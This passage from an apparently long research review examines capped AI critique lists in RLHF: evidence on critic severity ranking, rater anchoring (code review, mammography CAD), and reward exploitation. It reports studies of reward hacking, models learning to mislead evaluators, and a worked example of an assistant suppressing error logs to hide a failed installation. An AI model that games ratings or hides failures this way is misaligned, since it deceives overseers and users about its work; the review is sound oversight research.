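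The curve let the team pick a balance without retraining the critic, but they wrote that they "do not currently know what balance is optimal" for helping raters in RLHF. The curve is also more useful for deciding how long a list should be than how to order it. The search scores each critique as a whole and never ranks its comments against each other. But it also drops critiques between rounds, which acts as a kind of hidden cap. If a critique opens with a serious but obscure flaw and the reward model gives it a low score, the search drops it in the first round, along with anything it might have mentioned later.

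### Critics that flood their lists

Training can make a critic's list much longer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained a model to critique two answers and then pick the better one. Part of its reward depended on how well its critiques matched those of human annotators. The researchers first measured the match by recall, the share of the human critiques that the model also made. Recall doesn't penalize unnecessary critiques, and the model learned to write an excessive number of them. Its training reward went up while its benchmark results got worse.

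The researchers then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's critiques that match a human one. In long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its reward for matching rose unreasonably, probably because each repetition counted as another match, and its choices between answers got worse. For example, if the annotator made four points and the model writes four critiques, one of which matches, recall and precision are both 25% and F1 is 0.25. If the model repeats the matching critique nine more times and every copy counts, precision rises to 77% and F1 to 0.38, although the model has matched no new points. The researchers then told the model that computed the match to check for repetition first.

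No human rater read these critiques, so the experiment can't show how flooding affects ratings. But a critic that assists raters has the same incentive to flood. If a developer trains it for recall and relies on a cap to shorten the list, the ranking determines nearly everything the rater sees.

### AI severity against expert severity

Few studies have compared an AI critic's severity judgements with those of experts, and the most direct comparison is small. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had four language models label the severity of 18 defects in an AI agent system from written descriptions. The panel's most common label matched the original one in 72% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.81, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from near chance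 to near perfect. The original labels also came from the study itself, not from a separate expert panel.

Other measurements test whether a model's severity ratings are repeatable, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) had GPT-4o rate usability flaws from 0 to 4 in two separate evaluations. Agreement between the two was moderate, with weighted kappas near or above 0.6, but a model can overrate the same trivial flaw both times.

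Studies of scientific peer review offer larger samples. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviews put critical flaws before minor ones, using 600 machine learning papers and five AI reviewing systems. Each valid flaw in a review counts 2 if critical and 1 if minor, divided by log₂(position + 1). The total is divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect order scores 1. Human reviewers averaged 0.975 and CycleReviewer, one of the AI systems, 0.969.

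These nearly perfect scores come from a lenient measure. A review with one critical flaw and three minor ones scores 0.84 even if the critical flaw comes last, where a cap of three would hide it, and a random order averages 0.90. A review that lists only critical flaws or only minor ones scores 1 in any order. The flaws were also labeled as critical or not by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The result makes it unlikely that AI reviewers order flaws at random, but it doesn't show how often a cap would hide the worst flaw.

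The best evidence against premise 2 is Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could make at most five per paper. The AI reviewers were right less often than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, at 82–86% against 92%. But their correct criticisms were more significant on average, scoring between 1.53 and 1.61 out of 2 against 1.39, so the models evidently didn't fill their lists with trivial points. Part of the difference may come from length, since human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine points each, which left more room for minor ones.

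In the same study, Kim and colleagues singled out the human reviewers' criticisms that the scientists had judged correct, highly significant and well supported. The three AI reviewers together raised 59% of these, compared with 46% of all human criticisms. The study doesn't show how many of the important problems they didn't raise had gone unnoticed and how many they had left out to stay within the limit of five. The scientists also said the AI reviewers tended to be overly critical of minor issues, one of the three main causes of incorrect AI criticisms.

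Reviews in everyday use look less well balanced. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) sorted 2,000 AI-generated code reviews by theme and compared them with human ones. Best practices and standards made up 30.8% of the AI reviews, more than four times their share of human reviews. Security made up 2.0%, against 19.1% for humans, and correctness and reliability were under-represented by 42.6%. When the AI system raised correctness, security or code quality, engineers acted on its comments about as often as on human ones. So the comments were good enough, but too few of them covered the themes where serious flaws are most likely. Theme is only a rough stand-in for severity, since some security comments are trivial and some complaints about standards are serious.

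AI reviewers of scientific papers have a similar problem with emphasis. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that language models treat a paper as one unit, while human reviewers weigh the main text and the appendix differently. Issues from supplementary material can then fill a review and distract from the main contribution. Some of those issues are real problems. The human and AI reviews also covered different papers from different years.

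Yet AI critics don't always focus on surface flaws. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model tested criticized writing quality less often than human reviewers did, by 5 to 12 percentage points. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, also criticized some weightier matters less often than humans did, the validity of conclusions by 9 points and the suitability of the evaluations by 10, but it criticized a paper's impact 17 points more often. These biases differ from model to model, so a developer would have to measure them for the critic in use.

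Together, the measurements support a weaker form of premise 2. Severe flaws tend to rank higher than trivial ones, especially with recent models, but the order is far from exact. Whether repairing a displayed flaw is rewarded depends on how it compares with the flaw just below the cap. The two often have similar ranking scores, so a rough ranking is especially likely to put them in the wrong order.

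Experts often disagree about how serious a flaw is. When two scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rated the same correct criticism as significant, marginally significant or not significant, they agreed only 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31). A ranking can hardly match expert severity ratings more closely than experts match each other. This disagreement matters less when comparing a path check that an attacker can bypass with a badly named variable than when comparing the many flaws that fall between them in severity.

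## Whether raters find the flaws they are not shown

A cap does little harm if raters find the hidden flaws on their own. In the worked model, λ is the share of the tail's severity that enters the rating anyway, and premise 3 is that λ is low. No published experiment appears to have measured λ for a capped list, but several have compared how well people find problems with and without an AI's suggestions.

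### People asked to list every flaw

Saunders and colleagues ran an experiment on a similar question in 2022. They gave labelers a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary of one topic in it, and told them to write as many different critiques as they could. In the assisted conditions, labelers also saw the model's ranked list of up to eight critiques. They could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there.

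The summaries came from the model, from people working honestly, and from the same people trying to mislead by planting a flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers worked on each kind with and without assistance, which made six conditions. Six labelers worked on each summary, one per condition, and none had seen the passage before. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

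| | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries that received any critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the author of the misleading summary judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel critiques per misleading summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

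With assistance, labelers found about 50% more critiques, and the extra ones were valid about as often as the rest. Most were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones.

The last row is relevant to the concern that a list of critiques stops people from looking further. Valid and novel critiques rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.24, with standard errors of 0.05 or 0.06. The rise could easily be chance, but a fall of more than half is unlikely. Assisted labelers also took slightly longer than unassisted ones, which doesn't suggest they stopped early.

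Assisted labelers found more critiques than unassisted ones, but this is less reassuring than it looks because their total appears to include critiques they adopted from the model. They adopted about as many as unassisted labelers found in all, and edited only 15.3% of them. For every 100 critiques unassisted labelers found, assisted labelers found about 150, with about 100 from the model and 50 of their own, so their own contribution fell by about half. Some of that drop is harmless, since a labeler who would have spotted a flaw anyway may just click on the model's version of it, but the experiment can't distinguish this from labelers searching less.

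The 27% can serve as a rough value of λ for a well-hidden flaw. Suppose the cap hides the path check in the Python function from the worked model, 27% of raters notice it unaided, and each of them deducts its full severity. On average, fixing the path check raises the rating by 1.35 points, about a quarter of the 5 points it should add. Fixing the crash raises the rating by 0.35 points instead of 4, and renaming the variable still lowers it by 2.65 points.

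The true figure could be higher or lower. The people who wrote the misleading summaries tried to make the flaws hard to find, and accidental flaws may be easier to spot. But these labelers had to write down every flaw, while a rater who only has to choose a score has less reason to keep looking.

### Contractors working from a critic's draft

McAleese and colleagues tested assistance differently. Contractors wrote critiques of code, and in the assisted condition the form already contained CriticGPT's critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Assisted contractors often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted some of them. They less often rewrote comments or added new ones.

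The finished critiques show the same pattern. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They deleted some of CriticGPT's false and trivial claims, but their critiques still contained more such claims than those written without help.

If the contractors had regularly found severe bugs that CriticGPT missed, the combined critiques should have been more comprehensive than the model's, but they were not. The model's draft therefore seems to have limited what the team reported. If raters saw only the top-ranked critiques, the draft would be shorter and the limit presumably lower. However, the critic did find the flaws left out of that draft, and people may spot such flaws more easily than those it missed.

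Looking harder might not help much either. The researchers gave three reasons why contractors did worse than the models, and only the first is a matter of effort. In order of importance, the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the inserted bugs were very hard to spot.

### Where developers look after an AI review

The clearest evidence that a list narrows people's attention comes from a controlled experiment on code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 quality problems in 12 small programs. The problems ranged from duplicated code to logic errors, but excluded obvious ones such as a crash. The researchers had 29 developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, write 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from nothing, a third from a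 review written by GPT‑4, and a third from a review that listed exactly the planted problems. The researchers told developers that an AI had written this last kind of review.

Developers kept, on average, 89% of the issues GPT‑4 raised. Their final reviews were longer than reviews written from scratch and reported more issues (11.8 against 7.7). But both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems, even though GPT‑4's reviews already contained 42% of them on average.

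These figures give a rough idea of how well the assisted developers searched beyond the list. If they had found half of the remaining 58%, as developers working alone would have, they would have found about 71% of the planted problems in total. They found 50%, so they caught only about one in seven of the problems that GPT‑4 hadn't mentioned. This calculation mixes means and medians, and it assumes that the problems GPT‑4 missed were no harder for people to find than the others. It probably overstates how much the list narrowed their search, but the difference between one half and one seventh is large enough to allow for a good deal of error.

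At λ = 1/7, fixing the path check in the Python function gains the policy about 0.7 points, and fixing the crash lowers the rating by about 0.3.

Developers also found fewer issues themselves. Those given GPT‑4's list added an average of 4.7 issues per review, not counting the ones they kept from the list, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone and 5.6 for those given the complete list of planted problems. As in the summary experiment, some of this drop occurs because developers don't need to report a problem that is already on the list.

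Duplication is a worse explanation for where the developers looked. Reviews from each group commented on about as many lines of code, but developers working alone picked different lines from one another. Their reviews covered 484 distinct lines in total, compared with 371 for the reviews that started from GPT‑4's. This matters for training because a reward model learns from many raters. A hidden flaw will lower some of the ratings if each rater searches a different part of an answer, but it may lower none if they all follow the same list.

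Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the additional ones that people found averaged 1.8, and the additional ones that GPT‑4 found averaged 1.6. The AI review therefore mainly added milder issues. One problem it missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

Tufano and colleagues' experiment was small. They estimated that GPT‑4's review had almost exactly zero effect on the chance of finding a planted problem, but with enough uncertainty that it could have halved or doubled the odds. Most of the planted problems also concerned maintainability, and GPT‑4 is now an old model. A newer critic would list more of the serious problems, so its omissions would do less harm, but this tells us little about whether people look for the problems it omits. *(When) Should a Software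 Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests more recent code review agents, still cites a controlled study with these findings as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

Radiologists have worked with this kind of help for much longer. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the reader decides whether to call the patient back. A cancer the software doesn't mark is much like a flaw below the cap, especially if the software has marked other areas of the image.

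Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, showed 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, to 20 readers who could see the software's output. They chose cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. A second group of 19 readers judged the same cases without the software. The readers with the software detected significantly fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Because the two groups were different people, some of the difference may reflect skill, but that wouldn't explain why it was greatest for those cancers.

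Later laboratory work points the same way. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, review experiments in which people missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but missed more than they did without the software when the cancer lay outside the marked area.

Overall results are more mixed because they combine the gains on marked cancers with the losses on unmarked ones. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it, although the software had marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. They also recalled more healthy patients with the software, 23.9% against 16.9%. However, *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no benefit. AuntMinnieEurope,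 a radiology news site, reported that a British trial also found no benefit, though a closer analysis found that the software helped or harmed depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

Some readers find what the software misses. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a study of chest X-rays, the software missed 13 lesions, and 12 of those were found by at least one reader. That is encouraging for a developer who collects many ratings of each answer, but it doesn't show that a typical reader would find them. Readers also rejected some correct findings that the software showed them. When it pointed out lesions that they had missed at first, they accepted 74% of the distinct ones and only 55% of the obscure ones.

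The comparison with critiques is loose because a mark on an image draws the eye automatically, and a written critique may not. Patterson and Kunar tested whether marks are necessary for the effect by replacing them with a message next to the image. In four experiments, 152 non-experts each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the software missed 10 of the 30. Participants still relied on it too much. They missed fewer cancers when a definite message ("Cancer Present") appeared only as an alert than when every image carried a verdict, including "Cancer Absent". So a capped list may do less harm if nothing about it implies that the rest of the answer is sound.

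The order of work matters too. Laboratory studies that Patterson and Kunar cite found that people detected cancers best when they examined the image first and saw the software's marks afterwards. Tufano and colleagues likewise suggested showing developers the AI review only after they had submitted their own comments. A developer collecting ratings could ask raters to note flaws before the critic's list appears. This would preserve raters' ability to find flaws unaided but not improve it, and each answer would take longer to rate.

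Few of these studies observed how participants searched. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that much more research has measured radiologists' accuracy and reading time than how they scan an image when software marks are present.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Even a rater who keeps looking for flaws may look for the wrong thing. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who judged answers from an AI model they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-choice questions covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban, so few participants could rely on their own knowledge.

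In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT‑3.5 about them, and answered again. The model on its own was right 75% of the time. People were right 71% of the time after talking to it, slightly less than if they had always accepted its answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did when the model was wrong, though the researchers found this in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

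The second study is closer to assisted rating. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, showed them GPT‑4's answers to 48 questions, and had them spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of questions worth investigating, which GPT‑4 had written and labeled by priority. This was much like a ranked list of places where the answer might be wrong.

The list of GPT‑4's suggestions didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first of two waves of recruitment the list seemed to do slight harm (72% against 74%), but the difference disappeared in the second wave, which was smaller and paid a bonus for correct answers. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction, so much of the list was unlikely to help. Recchia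 and colleagues suggested that the list might also have split people's attention between its suggestions and their own ideas.

Online research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to people taking any evidence for one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. If a rater already expects an answer to be good, checking the parts that the critic didn't mention could have the same effect, since most of those parts will be correct.

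The studies didn't involve critiques of flaws, and choosing the right one of two answers is a narrower task than grading an essay or a program. A list of specific errors also gives a rater some reason to distrust the answer, which might counter this bias. But extra research time alone doesn't guarantee that a rater will notice what the critic left out.

### Discounting for the cap

Raters can account for hidden flaws without finding them. A developer could tell raters that the list shows at most three critiques, and they could lower their scores to allow for the rest.

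A warning to raters may not change much. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about the software's drawbacks had no effect in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in the second. Patterson and Kunar add that marks still attract attention after people are told to ignore them.

Suppose, though, that the warning works perfectly and every rater takes c points off every answer. For two answers with displayed deductions d₁ and d₂, the difference between them is

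(d₁ + c) − (d₂ + c) = d₁ − d₂

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so raters choose each answer as often as before. If raters score answers one at a time, the discount lowers every score by c, and the policy's best answer stays the same. The discount makes the ratings a more accurate measure of answer quality, which is useful for deciding whether a model is fit for release, but it gives the policy no reason to fix a hidden flaw.

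A rater might instead take visible flaws as a sign of hidden ones and raise each deduction by half. This worsens the reversal in the worked model, because the policy now loses 6 points instead of 4 for renaming the variable in the Python function. In a direct comparison on the earlier scale, raters would choose the improved function 18% of the time instead of 27%.

For a discount to reward the repair of hidden flaws, it has to be smaller for answers that have fewer or milder ones. That requires information about the tail. The cheapest kind is a count, such as a note that the critic listed two more problems. If raters deduct 4 points for each hidden critique, which happens to be the average severity of the two hidden flaws in the Python function, single repairs change the rating as follows:

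| Flaw fixed | No discount, or the same discount for all | Deductions raised by half | 4 points off per hidden critique | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, variable name | −4 | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| B, crash | −1 | −1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| C, comment | −3 | −4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| D, path check | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| E, unclosed file | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The count removes every reversal in this example and comes close to the true improvements, but it works this well only because the example's critic makes no false claims. With a real critic, each false or trivial critique in the tail would lower the policy's score as much as a security hole would, and raters couldn't tell them apart. The policy could then gain 4 points by removing something harmless that the critic tends to complain about, or by hiding a serious flaw so well that the critic doesn't list it.

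## Whether training exploits what the rating leaves out

If raters neither see the flaws below the cap nor infer them, their ratings cover only part of an answer's quality. Premise 4 is that training is strong enough to exploit this, improving the rated part while the rest stays bad or gets worse. This may not happen, because a policy that learns to fix displayed flaws might become more careful in general, or training might end before the hidden flaws have changed much.

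### A score that covers only some qualities

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when a machine optimizes an incomplete score. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. A constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine optimizes a proxy that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

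If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a covered attribute, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This may do little harm if the floors are high. The main theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact.) Then optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough for that level. If the compactness condition fails, this guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

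Diminishing returns help to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is the person's utility, C is the constraint and sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. It is the utility gained from a little more of the attribute, relative to how much of the constraint that uses up. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, given that utility and the constraint are both sums over attributes and that raising any attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint.

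The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below 0, optimization raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to 0, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own run, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell whichever two attributes the proxy covered. Because utility rose before it fell, the length of training matters.

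This model applies to a capped list when some kind of flaw nearly always ranks below the cap, as flaws that are hard to confirm may. Avoiding that flaw is then an attribute the rating omits, and training will shift effort away from it whenever that effort would raise the rating more elsewhere. The harm depends on how bad the flaw can get. A function whose security nobody rates can become very dangerous, but the worst hidden error in a short summary is usually milder.

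In general, though, which critiques a capped list hides depends on the answer. The critique of the path check is hidden when the Python function has five flaws and shown when it has two. The theorem assumes that the proxy always omits the same attributes. It also assumes that the proxy rises whenever a covered attribute improves, but under a cap, renaming the variable lowers the rating. The theorem therefore can't show that every cap leads to disaster.

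A later result in the same paper is closer to the case of a severity-ranked list. Suppose the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, and each new proxy covers the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. If the machine wastes no resources and changes the world only slightly between updates, every step raises true utility until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal. A severity-ranked list has a similar effect when developers keep collecting fresh ratings, because raters see the next-worst flaw once a worse one is fixed. But unlike sensitivity, severity doesn't account for how hard a flaw is to fix. The result also requires frequent updates, so it doesn't cover a developer who collects one batch of ratings, fits a reward model and trains against it for a long time.

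Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the omitted attributes stay constant, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Developers often penalize a policy for drifting from its starting point. This slows the decline of hidden qualities, but it doesn't target them specifically and also holds back improvements.

### Raters who see part of the behaviour

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model raters who see only some of what a policy does, form a belief about the rest, and prefer the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so if it has unlimited comparisons and the same behaviour always produces the same observations, it trains the policy to maximize how good its behaviour looks to raters on average.

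The analysis separates two mistakes. A rater who thinks that behaviour was better than it was makes an overestimation error, and one who thinks it was worse makes an underestimation error. Lang and colleagues then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference, and raters overestimate it by more on average.
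- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the policy by less on average, but its true return is lower than the reference's.

They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

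In their log-file example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater reads only the log. The assistant can add code that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The assistant earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt, plus a penalty r if it hid the failure. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

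| What happens after the drivers are in | True return | Return as the rater estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs successfully | 11 | 11 |
| The assistant stops without trying | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA fails and the error is in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |

A hidden failure gets a better rating than a logged one whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, hiding a failure improves the rating unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a log that reports no failure is concealing one.

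Suppose r is 1, installation succeeds half the time and h is 50%. Trying the installation with normal logging has an average true return of 3.5 and looks like 3.5. Suppressing errors has a true return of 3 but looks like 4.5, so training favours it, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

A rater who is too suspicious causes the other failure. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time and h is 90%. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But the rater suspects a hidden failure and values stopping at −4.4, while valuing an attempt with normal logging at its true return of −2.5. Training then favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the log shows the rater that the assistant isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues simulated both cases with an artificial rater and a reward model fitted to its choices, and the policies made the predicted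 mistakes.

A capped list fits this framework better than it fits the incomplete score, because the framework allows what the rater sees to depend on the whole answer. If the true return is minus the true loss and the rater thinks nothing is hidden, adding a conspicuous misspelling to the original Python function raises its rating by 1 and lowers its true return by 1. The rater's overestimate then grows from 8 points to 10, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the original function.

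However, the theorem doesn't fit this setting exactly. Raters see the whole answer and can notice flaws that aren't on the list, so their observation is everything they notice, not only the list. The theorem also requires that the same behaviour always produces the same observation, but a critic that samples its critiques may produce a different list each time.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the policy can write flawless answers. If the critic makes no false claims, a flawless answer has an empty list of critiques and gets the best possible rating, so the best policy also gets the best ratings. The cap can then do lasting harm only if training stops or gets stuck before the policy reaches that point. On hard tasks, where no policy writes flawless answers, the cap can do harm even if training runs to the end.

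If raters know that they see at most three critiques, it can help to take extra points off only when the list is full, because a shorter list is complete. Taking the same number of points off every answer would not change which answer they prefer. With an extra 4-point deduction for full lists, the original function loses 11 points instead of 7, and the function with only D and E still loses 8. Fixing A, B and C then raises the rating by 3, where it used to lower it by 1. This works only if critics sometimes produce short lists. If a critic fills every list with trivial or false claims, every answer gets the same deduction.

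### Programs that pass the easy tests

Both analyses describe where optimization ends up if it runs long enough. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on how far ordinary training gets. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs, and asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

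The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering model. One imitated people who had judged answers to this kind of question without a time limit, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people tended to check programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more of the untrained policy's programs passed it.

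This reward resembles a cap of two. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, and all but two had no influence on training. The reward also correlated better with human judgement (0.59) than the full set of tests did (0.49). The correlation between two people's judgements was 0.63.

To evaluate the policies, the researchers gave 35 freelancers three minutes per question and 10 engineering and computer science students ten minutes per program. The students could write and run their own tests. The researchers used both groups' judgements to measure the effect of training, but never as the reward.

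| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

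The policies barely became more correct in any of the three cases. For a fair comparison, the researchers computed the last column only on problems that both the untrained and the trained policy got wrong. The errors had therefore become harder to notice.

The evaluators' feedback suggested that the question-answering policy cherry-picked or invented evidence and made consistent but false arguments. The programming policy wrote programs that were harder to read, passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong, and contained fewer common errors that people usually check for. This roughly matches the prediction from the argument about caps that training removes conspicuous errors but leaves subtle ones.

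Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no critic, however. An AI critic would have pointed out some of the errors they missed, and the question for a capped list is how much of that help the cap removes. The set of tests left out of the reward was also fixed, so passing a simple test could not bring a hidden one into the reward. The models were small even for 2024, but later experiments with stronger judges found similar problems.

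### Rubrics that leave qualities out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, separates two ways a score can go wrong. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted criteria. An AI judge, called the verifier, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

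In each domain, the researchers trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both verifiers against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak one agreed on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria.

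Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They defined

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

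By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the new credits the policy was earning were ones the panel unanimously judged wrong. The true rates are probably higher, because a credit didn't count as wrong if even one judge dissented. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, started at about the same rate in the medical domain and also rose by about 25 points. These increases happened even though the runs included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

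A typical error was to give credit for a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. Both verifiers made much the same mix of errors, and the mix hardly changed during training, but the weak verifier made about seven times as many. The equivalent for human raters would be misjudging flaws they are shown, and better raters or judges would reduce these errors.

The problem with the cap is more like an omission from the rubric, which a strong verifier doesn't fix. In the medical run with the strong verifier, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. In a comparison of 432 prompts that excluded ties, the panel's choices with and without the rubric differed on 72%.

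The policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. When the panel scored them without the rubric, the average overall score fell from 4.91 to 3.89 out of 7, and all three judges gave lower overall scores. The safety score fell by 0.15. In the science run with the strong verifier, where the decline was smallest, the trained policy won only 37.6% of overall comparisons.

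To find out why quality fell, the researchers sorted almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they contained more incorrect claims.

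A critic's list, by contrast, deducts for errors. But under a cap, errors beyond the first few don't lower the rating on average if rank is unrelated to severity. A policy whose answers already fill the list could therefore also write longer answers, gain credit for completeness and leave the additional errors in the part of the list raters don't see. The rubric study makes this plausible but didn't test it, because its rubrics didn't change with the answer and contained no critiques.

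The evidence that the imbalance of criteria caused the decline is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They trained only one policy per setting, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. They also told the judges without a rubric to score a long answer with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers and may account for part of the 78.4%.

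A developer could easily miss such a decline. On HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the strong verifier rose from 0.21 to 0.31. But when judges compared its answers without a rubric, its overall quality score fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

The researchers also developed a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the policy without the rubric. Under the weak verifiers, this gap stopped closing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, while the training reward kept rising. The gap can't detect a decline in a quality that the rubric omits, because the rubric defines the target. Under the strong verifiers, it kept closing until the end of training even as the judges without a rubric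 came to prefer the untrained model.

### How quickly training finds a planted weakness

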